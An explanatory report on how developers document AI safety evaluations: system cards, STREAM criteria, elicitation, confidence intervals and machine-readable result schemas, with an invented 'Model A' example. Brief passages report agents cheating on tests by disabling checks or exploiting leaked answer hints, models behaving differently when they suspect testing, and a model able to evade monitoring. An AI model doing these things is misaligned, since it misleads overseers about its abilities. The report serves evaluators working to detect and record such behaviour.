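# Standard documentation formats for evidence from AI safety evaluations

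## What is a safety record, and who uses it?

A safety record is all the documents, public or not, that give evidence on how safe an AI model is. Most of that evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its protections hold. The best-known document is the model report, which a developer publishes with a new model and usually titles a "model card" or "system card". Risk reports, outside testers' reports and confidential filings make up much of the rest. Developers follow no common format for any of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests and finds little consistency in what model reports disclose about how developers ran those tests.

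In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a report assessing whether their newest model could help someone design a novel biological weapon. Both used AAV capsid packaging prediction, a test developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Adeno-associated viruses (AAVs) do not cause disease, and gene therapists use them to carry DNA into cells. The capsid is the virus's protein shell. The model must predict which altered shells will still assemble, a skill that a designer of new viruses would need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, put the model above the company's benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, put Astra below the company's threshold.

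| | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences to predict | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Labelled examples to learn from | None | 5,000 |
| Internet | None | Web search |
| Score | AUROC | Spearman rank correlation |
| Line to beat | Score of ESM-2, a public protein model | 0.600 (ESM-2 scores 0.288) |
| Result | Above the line; scores appear only in a chart | 0.528, below the line |

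The two scores are on different scales. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random working shell above a random failing one, while Spearman correlation measures how closely the model's whole ranking matches the laboratory's. Anthropic asked whether the model could beat ESM-2 by reasoning alone, while OpenAI set its cutoff at more than twice ESM-2's score. Astra also beat ESM-2, though with 5,000 labelled examples, so one result is "above" and the other "below" partly because the companies chose different cutoffs. Both companies concluded that their model fell short of their highest biological threshold, Anthropic despite its result on this test and OpenAI partly because of its result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists five choices to standardise before anyone compares models: datasets, prompts, scoring, temperature (how random the model's outputs are) and access conditions. The two Dyno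 tests differ on at least three of them.

Results can be hard to compare even when companies use the same questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both also run a virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, on which 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. Anthropic uses that average as its threshold, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Both models scored above 55%, so the choice of threshold made no difference this time. Comparisons over time are also unreliable. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, two of its older models swapped places in the ranking, a change it does not regard as meaningful.

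### The basic terms

Such tests are based on a threat model, a specific account of how a model could lead to harm and through whom. Anthropic uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In one, a person with something like an undergraduate science degree uses the model to make a known weapon. In the other, a well-resourced team uses the model to help develop a new weapon, in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

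From the threat model a developer derives a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* spells out the step: the company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. A safety framework of this kind is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about the results. (The company updated its own in April 2026 and still builds it around these thresholds, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.)

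Ordinary evaluations measure a threshold indirectly, by testing whether a model can help with a bottleneck, because developers don't let novices try to build weapons. OpenAI assumes that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things holding novices back, so it runs four tests of laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. Astra exceeded the cutoff on three, and OpenAI treats it as having reached the "High" threshold as a precaution.

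A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks more requests, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users. Anthropic treats the underlying model as able to help with known weapons but still rates the catastrophic risk as low, though "not negligible". A developer can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold. Astra reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two levels for cyberattacks, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections.

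### From datasheets to risk reports

Standard documentation for machine learning began with data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with one listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their version is a set of questions about why someone made a dataset, what is in it, how they collected it and what others should use it for. It is mainly for people who make or use datasets, and was not meant to prove what a dataset contains.

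Later that year, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM, set out a format for documenting finished AI services. The format is based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that its product meets a standard. The group chose to document the service because one service may chain several models together. For example, a speech translator can combine speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. They pointed out that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe.

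Model cards came next. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page document with nine sections, and filled in examples for a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. They were concerned that models make more errors for some groups than for others. Commercial face-analysis systems had worked worst for groups such as darker-skinned women, and this was discovered only after the systems were in use. A model card therefore breaks results down by group and states the developer's intended uses.

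The first system cards had a different purpose from today's. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented one for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta reasoned that a model card could not explain such a system, because the same kind of image classifier may filter harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. Meta hoped that non-experts would read the system card. In *System Cards Go Hard*, Fakier dates OpenAI's regular use of the term to GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI used that card to describe the safety problems the model raised and what the company had done about them, which is closer to the purpose of system cards now.

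Readers can no longer tell from a document's name what it will contain. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, contrasts Meta's model card for LLaMA, which broke down the training data by source, with its card for LLaMA 2, which mentioned only a new mix of public data. xAI titled a 2026 document *Grok 4.20 System Card* but calls it a "model card" in the second sentence. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to be two pages at most, but Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long.

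Risk reports are the most recent addition. Google DeepMind limits its model cards to "essential information" (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025) and reported severe risks separately in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models. Its August 2026 report describes the situation as of 15 July. Because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a change that would not fit naturally in a document about a single new model.

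Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting, argue in *EvalCards* that the older forms fall short for general-purpose models, even when developers fill them in carefully. A model card does not tie each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric, and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. A FactSheet needs adapting before a reader can separate evidence about the model from facts about the service around it. A datasheet describes a dataset but gives no overall account of the model tested on it.

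A deeper mismatch is in what a score means. A low score is a warning for a smile detector, which does harm when it fails, but it is reassuring in a test for dangerous abilities. The reader then has to know whether the developer tried hard enough to get a high score. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and number of attempts used to bring out a model's full ability. A smile detector's card hardly needed to mention elicitation, but it can decide the verdict on a model like Astra. On one of OpenAI's laboratory tests, Astra answered 63.33% of questions correctly, well under the 80% threshold. It had also refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%.

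### Readers and their decisions

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for a model card, including software developers, policymakers and people the model affects, but none of the seven has to decide whether to release the model.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that a company should start with the reader and the decision that reader faces, then publish what is material, meaning anything whose omission could reasonably sway the decision. They expect no single report to satisfy everyone, since some readers care about the model, some about the system around it and some about the company. Both declare ties to Partnership on AI, whose disclosure recommendations the article discusses. Wallace works there, and Allison-Hope has it as a client. Their background is in sustainability reporting, and much of their work concerns investors.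 Their principle applies to safety evidence better than one of their examples does. They doubt that benchmark results mean much to policymakers, yet the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own technical tests on Astra.

Inside the developer, a release committee decides whether to release a model, in what form and with which safeguards. It can ask to see everything but may have little time, since McCaslin and colleagues note that the teams that run and review the tests often work under intense pressure. An average is a poor guide for such a committee because it can hide disagreement. For example, Anthropic reported that of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1's help with weapons scenarios, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero.

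Regulators decide whether a developer has met its legal duties and whether to step in. They need to compare the results with the developer's own framework, and some of the information they need is too sensitive to publish.

Outside evaluators must decide what to test and how strong a conclusion their findings support. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. These limits can restrict what evaluators conclude. In its contribution to the Astra card, for example, the UK institute found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it had not finished testing the model as an agent and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. Evaluators also write parts of the record themselves.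 For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biological content filters so that the testers could test the model without them.

A company that builds on a model has nearly the opposite need. It wants to know how the model behaves with the safeguards its customers will meet, and where it must add its own controls. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software company Red Hat consider the list of known weaknesses perhaps the most useful part of a system card for such readers, because it shows where to put a guardrail or a human check.

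Researchers ask whether the verdict follows from the evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* did this for Mythos 5.1 using public material, and pointed out that Anthropic's conclusion on novel weapons depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human labour. Members of the public decide whether to use a product and what to ask of their governments, and few will read 200 pages. For Astra, OpenAI also provides a *Safety Overview*, a short list of findings that links to the full card.

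### Good tests, good reports and safe models

Readers can easily confuse how good an evaluation is, how well the developer reports it, and how safe the model is. McCaslin and colleagues limit their standard to the reporting, so a developer could meet it in full with a poor test.

OpenAI's card contains such a case. In one test, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. Exactly one always did, and the model was not supposed to know that, because it could then guess right one time in five. But a variable name in the test environment included the phrase "single_true", and some interim versions of the model worked out what it meant. Astra scored 0.0% against a threshold of 30%. OpenAI reported this flawed test well. It published the score, explained the leak and retired the test, so readers can give the zero very little weight. Anthropic's version of the Dyno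 test is, if anything, better designed than reported. Its sequences are unpublished, so the model cannot have memorised the answers, and Anthropic ran eight attempts per condition, but readers have to estimate the scores from a chart.

Neither quality makes a model safe. OpenAI reports openly that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems and that its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but reporting these dangers does not reduce them. A format also does not reveal whether the data are false. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

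### Model A

Model A is a fictional model used as an example from here on, and all its numbers are invented. It is a general-purpose model that reads text and images, writes code and uses software tools. Its developer, also fictional, plans to offer it in a chat application, sell access to businesses and keep the weights private. The developer's safety framework has one threshold for cyberattacks and one for biological weapons. A model reaches the biological weapons threshold if it gives a novice substantial help in making a known weapon.

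In a hypothetical test of 200 laboratory-troubleshooting questions, the developer decided in advance that it would judge the dangerous ability absent if a model scored below 40%, the rule-out line. Model A scores 31% with its refusal training in place, which is below the line, but a version without that training scores 46%, which is above it.

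## What must be recorded about a single evaluation?

Model A's two scores on the same test fall on opposite sides of the rule-out line, so a reader who saw only the lower one would draw the wrong conclusion. STREAM, a reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, lists the details readers need to avoid such mistakes. Version 1, from August 2025, has 28 criteria in six groups: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, performance, baselines, and interpretation.

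### How STREAM works

The three lead authors each wrote a separate draft based on a checklist that a co-author, Luca Righetti, had written for reports on weapons-related tests, then merged the drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two model reports, to see whether they gave the same grades.

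A report earns half a point on each criterion if it includes everything in the "minimum", and a whole point if it also includes all or most of the "full credit" details. The minimum for uncertainty, for example, is a confidence interval or a similar measure. Full credit also requires the number of runs, with the figures in the text, in a table or on a clearly labelled chart. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit throughout. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so few tests have to meet all 28.

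The model report itself must contain the information. If a test's designers published expert scores in their own paper but the developer leaves them out of the report, the developer doesn't get the credit.

Version 1 covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological risks. It was still the latest version later that year, when Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it to three reports for *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They found that grading still took some subjective judgement, so two of them assessed most tests independently, and all three then settled the differences.

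### What each group of criteria prevents

The threat-relevance criteria connect a test to a particular danger. The developer names the kind of person who might misuse the model, the type of weapon, and the ability the test measures. It also states which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that ability, and whether it chose those scores before testing. Finally, it gives a sample question and answer, with dangerous details removed. Without these items, a reader can mistake a test of textbook knowledge for a test of practical help. Reed and colleagues point to a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Readers cannot tell from the description whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan, so they cannot judge how worrying a high score would be.

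The largest group, with nine criteria, covers how people built and graded the test. It includes the number of questions, the answer format, the scoring rules, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded the answers, the report describes their qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. If another AI model did the grading, the report names it and compares its grades with those of experts. When these details are missing, a reader can blame or credit the model for a feature of the test. With a rigid answer key, a correct answer may be marked wrong because it is in different units. Errors in the key can keep every model's score well below 100%, which looks like a limit on the models' ability. Some grading models give higher marks to models from their own family.

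The elicitation criteria cover the model version, which safeguards were active, and what the testers did to get the best performance out of the model. Without this information, a reader can mistake refusals like Astra's, or too little effort by the testers, for a lack of ability. Testing only a version without safeguards may also understate the model's ability. In one OpenAI report, the model scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that training a model to stop refusing can also weaken it, and they recommend testing both versions.

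*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice on elicitation. The network, whose ten members include Canada, Singapore, the UK and the US, advises testers to record which settings they tried, which they rejected and why. They should also report how much reasoning the model could do and which company's servers ran it, since the same model's capabilities can differ materially between providers. Testers should choose their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. Otherwise they may pick prompts that happen to suit the scored questions, which would make the score too high.

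Under the performance criteria, a developer reports a summary score, its uncertainty and the results under different test conditions. An average can hide rare but dangerous answers, so McCaslin and colleagues expect the maximum to be useful too. In their made-up example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. It reaches 63.7% when it has better scaffolding (the software that helps a model work through a task) and a larger computing budget, and only the best of five attempts counts. A reader who saw only the average would underestimate what a persistent user could get from the model.

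Readers need a baseline to interpret a score. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. Comparing a model only with its predecessors can also hide a large total gain, because each step can look small. STREAM also requires details of how the experts took the test, such as their time limit, pay and the tools they could use. Rushed or unmotivated experts score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison.

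The interpretation criteria connect the results to the developer's verdict. The report states which evidence mattered most, what results would have changed the conclusion, and how the model might improve in the next three to six months. It also discloses how long staff had to study the results before release and whether they disagreed. Without this information, a reader may think the verdict depended on the tests when the developer would have reached it whatever the results, or may assume that staff agreed when several objected.

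### The Virology Capabilities Test

The answer format alone can hide a change in ability. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic and OpenAI both run, the model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. It has to pick the one correct option in the single-answer version and every correct option in the multiple-response version, where partial knowledge is much less useful.

OpenAI used the single-answer version for its April 2025 report on o3. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so a reader would conclude o3 was no better at this kind of problem. SecureBio later tested both models on the multiple-response version, which it recommends, and found a clear gap.

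| Answer format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 59% | 59% |
| Multiple response | 35% | 44% |

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, meaning it could no longer separate strong models. This can happen at scores well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. But format may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions.

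OpenAI did state which format it used. It could not have flagged a departure from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published that method only after the o3 report came out. In the same report, OpenAI clearly explained that it had converted another test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

The format also affects the comparison with people. The virologists' average of 22.1% comes from the multiple-response version, on which o3 scored about twice as high. A reader who compared that average with o3's 59% on the easier version would think o3 had scored more than two and a half times as high as the experts.

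### Evidence other than benchmarks

In a human uplift trial, some participants attempt a task with the help of an AI model and a control group attempts it without. *STREAM*'s appendix has only preliminary advice on such trials. The record should describe how the researchers recruited participants and what they meant by a "novice", which model and safeguards the participants used, and whether anyone trained them to use AI. It should also state the smallest effect the trial could detect. Otherwise, a reader can mistake "no significant difference" in a small trial for proof that the model gives no help.

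The record needs to describe the control group in as much detail as the group with AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains over what is already available, such as search engines and open-source documents. The result therefore depends on what the control group could use. Search engines now include AI-written material, and control participants may consult a chatbot after hours. Both can make the uplift look smaller. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

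*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for these trials, based on five questions:

- Does the outcome measure the ability of interest?
- Did access to AI cause the difference?
- To which people, tasks and settings does the finding apply?
- Are the statistics strong enough?
- Can others check the work?

The guidelines set a significance threshold of p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effect of AI. They also include a one-sentence template for the finding, which covers the participants, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison group, the length of the trial and the limits on generalising. A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes beyond what the trial supports. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better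 studies.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using software tools, need a record of the process as well as the result. STREAM already requires the number of subtasks, the criteria for success, the tools and the environment. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends measuring partial success and checking whether the agent did what it claimed to have done, neither of which a single pass rate would show.

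Agents can also cheat, for example by searching for the answers online, disabling a failing check or finding a solution file left in the test environment. The International Network advises testers to keep full logs and read transcripts, particularly of failures and odd results. It also suggests using AI models to scan large numbers of transcripts, provided people check a sample of the findings. The record should state how the testers looked for cheating and what they did with the affected results.

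In red-teaming, people or other models attack a system to find its weaknesses. STREAM version 1 and the network's guidance don't cover red-teaming or tests of safeguards, although some of STREAM's criteria also apply to them. A red team that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was skilled and tried hard. The record must therefore include the team's expertise, working hours and access, the kinds of attack it tried, and what it counted as a success. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a good record for benchmarks on which testers try to get past the safeguards. Their fictional red team spends 240 hours developing its methods and uses 47 jailbreaks, techniques for making a model ignore its safeguards.

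The number of attempts is just as important in a test of safeguards. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A report that the safeguards "blocked 99% of attacks" would overstate the protection against that user. The record should also list the filters and other protections that were active. The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to access the system the way its users do, with the same filters in place.

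### Who ran the test, and in what conditions

Two testers can run the same questions and reach different conclusions because one had a month and the other had three days. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard description of these circumstances, which can be a separate document or part of a model report. It has six parts:

- **Who:** the testers' expertise and background.
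- **What:** the purpose and scope of the test, and what would make its findings out of date.
- **How:** the procedure, and how to interpret the scores.
- **Access and resources:** the testers' access to the model, and their time, money and computing power.
- **Integrity:** who chose the testers, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they have.
- **Review:** who checked the work, and how readers can report an error.

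Testers are also meant to justify their choices throughout, and to state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

Staufer and colleagues checked 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 against this list. Twelve gave some information on the testers' expertise, but only seven stated what access or resources they had. Three covered how the organisation chose its testers, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even these mostly discussed the people who took the test as a human baseline. None stated what would make the findings out of date. The group scored only what the reports disclosed, so a low score does not show that a test was biased or poorly run.

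Access and conflicts of interest matter because outside testers usually depend on the developer. Some of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed pointed out that developers grant access voluntarily, and that commercial pressure to release a model can shorten testing. A reader who knows that a tester had four days and no access to a version without safeguards will give less weight to a finding of "no serious problems".

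A model may act differently when something in its instructions suggests that it is being tested, and such clues are unlikely to appear in ordinary use. The International Network advises testers to report any sign in the model's output that it recognised the test, and to discuss how this could have affected the result. The absence of such signs proves little, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure this unspoken awareness. The entry should state how the testers looked for signs, because a report that none were found means little if nobody read the transcripts.

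### Guidance from Canada and Singapore

The Canadian and Singaporean institutes each published guidance in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents both alongside the network's document. The Canadian guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is about disclosure, while the Singaporean guidance is mainly about how to run the test.

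ISED lists five things every evaluator should report: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The amount of detail should depend on how risky the system is. Evaluators should be open by default but may withhold dangerous material, attack methods, and questions that could end up in the training data of later models.

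The Singapore AI Safety Institute focuses on whole products, which combine a model with components such as filters, company data and tools. It recommends realistic test conditions, including any memory of earlier conversations, and tasks that resemble the product's real use. For instance, a medical note-taking system should be tested by having it work from summaries of consultations rather than answer multiple-choice questions. Because such results depend heavily on context, the institute calls for shared reporting standards to make them easier to compare.

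The two texts complement each other because the Canadian list covers disclosures that the Singaporean advice omits, such as whether the developer paid for the test, while the Singaporean advice covers how to make the test resemble real use of the product. Both are broader than STREAM, which is limited to chemical and biological benchmarks, but less exact. "Outline the methodology" leaves a lot to the writer, while STREAM specifies details to report, such as whether graders knew which answers came from a model.

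### Model A's entry

In the invented example, the developer then gives Model A, again without its refusal training, a second test of 150 new troubleshooting questions. The model answers 93 correctly, or 62%.

That percentage would probably have been different with another set of similar questions. A confidence interval gives a range for the score the model would get across all such questions. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

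**[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ [ 1 + z²/n ]**

Here *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.62 and *n* = 150, the interval is centred on 61.7% and extends 7.7 points either way, from 54% to 69%. The formula also reproduces an example from ISED, in which 83 correct answers out of 100 give a range of 74% to 89%.

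The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when a model gets everything wrong, which can happen in tests for dangerous abilities. For 0 correct answers out of 30, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0% to 11%.

A final score based on few questions has a wide interval. The International Network suggests, as a rough starting point, using 70% to 80% of the questions to choose prompts and the rest for the final score, but notes that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages. If Model A's developer had used 120 of its 150 questions to choose prompts, only 30 would have remained. A score of 18 out of 30 is 60%, almost the same as before, but the interval runs from 42% to 75%, so the true score could be close to the 40% rule-out line or far above it. In the example, the developer avoids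 this problem by choosing its prompts on the 200 questions from the earlier test.

| Item | Entry for Model A (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Threat | A novice tries to make a known biological weapon |
| Ability tested | Troubleshooting laboratory work |
| Questions | 150, unpublished; the model must select every correct option |
| Answer key | Written by two biologists and checked by two others |
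| Model version | Release candidate without refusal training; content filters off |
| Elicitation | Prompts chosen on 200 other questions; no web search; one attempt per question |
| Score | 93 of 150, or 62% (95% Wilson interval: 54% to 69%) |
| Human baseline | 12 biologists with doctorates averaged 57%, also without web search |
| Rule-out line | 40%, set before testing |
| Testers | Six of the developer's own staff, over nine working days |
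| Conflict of interest | The testers work for the developer and own shares in it |
| Signs of test awareness | In 4 transcripts the model wrote that it might be in a test; without these it scored 90 of 146, or 62% |
| Main limits | Written questions do not measure hands-on skill; a single run does not show variation between runs |
| Conclusion | The test does not rule out the dangerous ability |

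The experts' average lies inside the model's interval, so the test does not show that Model A is better than the experts. The interval reflects only random variation in which questions were in the test. It does not account for errors in the answer key or poor prompts, but the other rows help a reader judge those risks.

### The cost of long checklists

Teams that test models before a release are often short of time, and a list of 28 criteria could take hours away from testing. Staufer and colleagues accept that their own, shorter list has this drawback, particularly for small organisations. Developers may also write whatever scores well. ISED supports templates but warns that overly rigid reporting formats can encourage gaming.

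McCaslin and colleagues reply that STREAM mostly covers facts the testers already have, and that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria. They provide a three-page fill-in-the-blank template, which they hope might even save time. Developers can describe shared details, such as the threat model or the usual prompts, once for all their tests. To discourage box-ticking, the group replaced vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the test was developed.

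The reply is convincing for items such as the number of questions, the answer format and the model version, which testers must know to run the test. Reed and colleagues note that developers could fill some gaps by copying a few details from the paper that introduced the benchmark. The reply is weaker for items that need new work, such as recruiting experts for a baseline or checking an automated grader against people. STREAM gives full credit to developers that skip this work if they explain why. This reduces the burden, but a developer with a well-written excuse can earn as many points as one that did a careful check. Some criteria are required only "where applicable", and an outsider often cannot tell whether a developer left one out for a good reason.

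A hurried team could save more time by running fewer tests than by describing each one in less detail. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, whose advice UK AISI summarises, recommends that evaluators first work out which results would change the decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only where they find something. STREAM is compatible with this approach. If a test plays little part in the safety assessment, the developer can say so instead of setting and justifying score thresholds for it.

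## Can evaluation records be read and compared by machine?

Software could fill in some of the documentation, because testing tools already store many of the details needed to meet the STREAM standard. But developers mostly publish PDFs and web pages, and a program can't reliably determine whether "62%" in a PDF is the model's score, the experts' average or a threshold.

A schema avoids this problem by fixing the structure of a file. It lists the fields, marks which are required, and limits what each can hold, such as a number or one of three permitted words. A program can then reject a file that has no model name or has text where the score should be. It can also collect scores from thousands of files and compare only those that measure the same thing. The schemas described here mostly use JSON, a plain-text format in which every value has a label.

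Results can be misleading without labels that show how the test was run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test. The testers had used different harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and grades its answers.

Another example is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The formula is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some programs count the length in words and others in tokens, which are often fragments of words. For Llama-2-7B, the same error gives a perplexity of 8.79 by words and 5.47 by tokens. Researchers use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it, so a reader who compared a score by tokens with a score by words could wrongly conclude that it had.

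### Logs from testing tools

The most detailed machine-readable records are the logs that testing tools write automatically. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes the logs of Inspect, the institute's open-source tool. Inspect writes a log for every task, including tasks that crash or are interrupted. Each log records the model, the settings, any errors, the overall results, and each question with the model's answer and score. If a tester corrects a score, for instance because the automated grader had a bug, Inspect's editing function keeps the original score along with the tester's name and reason.

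These logs are used every day, but mostly inside the organisations that run the tests. They can be several gigabytes in size, and *Extending Inspect Framework Integrating Weights and Biases* notes that results usually stay in files on the tester's computer. Other popular tools, such as HELM and lm-eval-harness, write logs in incompatible formats.

### Every Eval Ever

Batzner and colleagues designed Every Eval Ever as a common format for results from any source. Their software converts logs from Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness automatically, and volunteers have written converters for public leaderboards. Each record describes one test run in four blocks, with an optional fifth:

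- **Source:** who produced the result, whether they developed the model, and whether the result comes from a test run or from a document such as a paper.
- **Model:** which model the testers used and how they accessed it, including whose servers ran it.
- **Settings:** choices such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
- **Results:** the score, its uncertainty, and whether a higher or lower number is better.
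- **Individual answers:** a separate file with each question, answer and score, and the tool calls if the model worked as an agent.

Part of a record for Model A's second troubleshooting test might look like this. All the details are invented, and the fragment omits identifiers and dates.

```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Lab",
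    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Model A release candidate, no refusal training",
    "id": "example-lab/model-a-rc-no-refusal"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "Laboratory troubleshooting",
    "metric_config": { "lower_is_better": false },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.62,
      "uncertainty": {
        "confidence_interval": { "lower": 0.54, "upper": 0.69 },
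        "num_samples": 150
      }
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": { "temperature": 1.0, "max_tokens": 8000 }
    }
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
    "hash_algorithm": "sha256",
    "checksum": "9f2c...e41b",
    "total_rows": 150
  }
}
```

The fragment shows that the format suits ordinary benchmarks better than tests for dangerous abilities. The entry "lower_is_better: false" means that a higher score is a better performance, but on this test a higher score is also more worrying. The format has no dedicated field for the 40% rule-out line or for the content filters that the developer switched off. The developer could add both as free-form details, but another company would probably label them differently, so a program could not match them up.

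By May 2026 the public database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that rerunning the tests instead of reusing the results would cost up to $370,000. Software checks each new record for missing fields and impossible values. Once the database accepts a record, nobody can delete or quietly overwrite it. Contributors publish a correction or retraction instead, and conflicting results, such as the two LLaMA scores, stay visible.

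Records of individual answers can expose errors that a total score hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the answers with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official file for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, each scored zero. In the rerun, the model produced answers, and its scores were low but above zero. In a test for dangerous abilities, a false zero like this would make a model look less dangerous than it is.

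Every Eval Ever is in use, but AI companies contribute little to it directly. About 71% of the records come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. The list of source organisations includes Google DeepMind, with 108 records, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. There are some signs of wider uptake. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, contributors can post their results to model pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with a link to the full record. Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, plans to base the results format for its AI tests on the Every Eval Ever schema.

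The format requires few fields, and temperature is optional. This lets the database include older results that a stricter standard would exclude, but it also allows records with very little information. In 98% of them, the service that ran the model is missing or marked "unknown".

### Evaluation Cards

The project *Evaluation Cards*, launched in June 2026 by the same coalition, combines these records with descriptions of models and benchmarks and displays them on a public website. To decide what a good report should contain, its creators extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. (The paper's abstract counts 10 interviews and 101,843 results, and its main text 12 and 101,955.)

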